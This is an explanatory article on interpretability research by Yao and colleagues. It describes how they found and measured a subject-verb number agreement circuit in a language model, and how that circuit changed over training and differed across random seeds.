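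To measure how much a set of neurons or heads contributes, Yao and colleagues used two quantities. Let G be the average log-odds the model gives to the correct verb over the wrong one. They replaced the activations of the set with their average over many sentences, which removes the information about number, and called the new log-odds G_avg. They also replaced them with the activations from the partner sentence, which has the opposite number, and called the result G_swap. Then

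necessity = (G − G_avg) / G
sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / 2G

2G is the full change that exchanging the subject itself would produce. In the billion-weight model, G was 3.48. Averaging the final circuit that Yao and colleagues put together lowered this value to 0.76, and swapping lowered it to −2.29, which makes the circuit 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. The circuit consists of one attention head and 18 of the model's roughly 131,000 neurons.

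Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are highly active for plural nouns but no more active for singular nouns than for words that are not nouns. The model seems to detect plurals and treat the singular as the default, which is consistent with it always choosing the singular early on. The attention head carries the information from the subject to "cabinet", where eight more neurons influence the verb. DAS, the method that looks for a direction to exchange, showed that nearly all of the head's effect is along one direction.

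Yao and colleagues found the circuit using one template, but it worked about as well on sentences with relative clauses, and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. It failed on templates with an added adverb. They chose some neurons by hand and warn that the circuit is not the model's complete mechanism, since another head carries part of the signal. Even so, they located a grammatical feature inside the model and measured its effect, which behavioural evidence alone could not do.

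The circuit changed during training. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about number. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it stayed so. Many of the neurons that had passed information about number to the old heads now passed it to the new one. The three leading heads at step 2,000 were not the same three as at the end in any of the 11 models.

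The number of neurons needed at the subject tended to fall, although not steadily. In the billion-weight model, reaching 50% on both measures took 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Almost all of the 21 neurons were also in the two larger sets, so training seems to have changed how much the model relied on a stable core of neurons. In two of the ten smaller models, the number rose sharply late in training, at exactly the points where their loss had jumped.

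Accuracy on agreement barely moved during these changes, so success at the task does not determine which mechanism the model uses, even within a single training run. The objective may still have contributed to the change, because the loss covers every token in the corpus and was still driving changes to the weights. A head in layer 13, for instance, might leave later layers more room to use the grammatical number it delivers. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit forms by chance from useful features and then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one, but they have not tested this.

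The ten models, trained from different seeds, converged only in part. Every run learned agreement at about the same time, came to rely on a few heads in the later layers, and generally needed fewer neurons as training went on, but the particular heads differed. Some of that difference is meaningless, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily and two runs could have the same mechanism under different labels. Labeling can't explain a shift from layer 15 to layer 13 within one run, however. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work on Pythia by Tigges and others (2024), which likewise found that the steps of the computation stayed the same during training while the parts that carried them out changed.

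How similar the circuits are across runs depends on the level of description. The circuit in the billion-weight model detects a plural subject, carries that information to the verb and favours the matching form. The circuits in the other models probably do the same, and someone who knew English and the objective could have guessed this. But finding out which layer carries the information, and how many neurons take part, requires examining the trained networks. The sample is narrow, since all 11 models belong to one family and had been pretrained but not trained further. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights, so they could move a circuit again, just as pretraining moved it after the model could already do the task.
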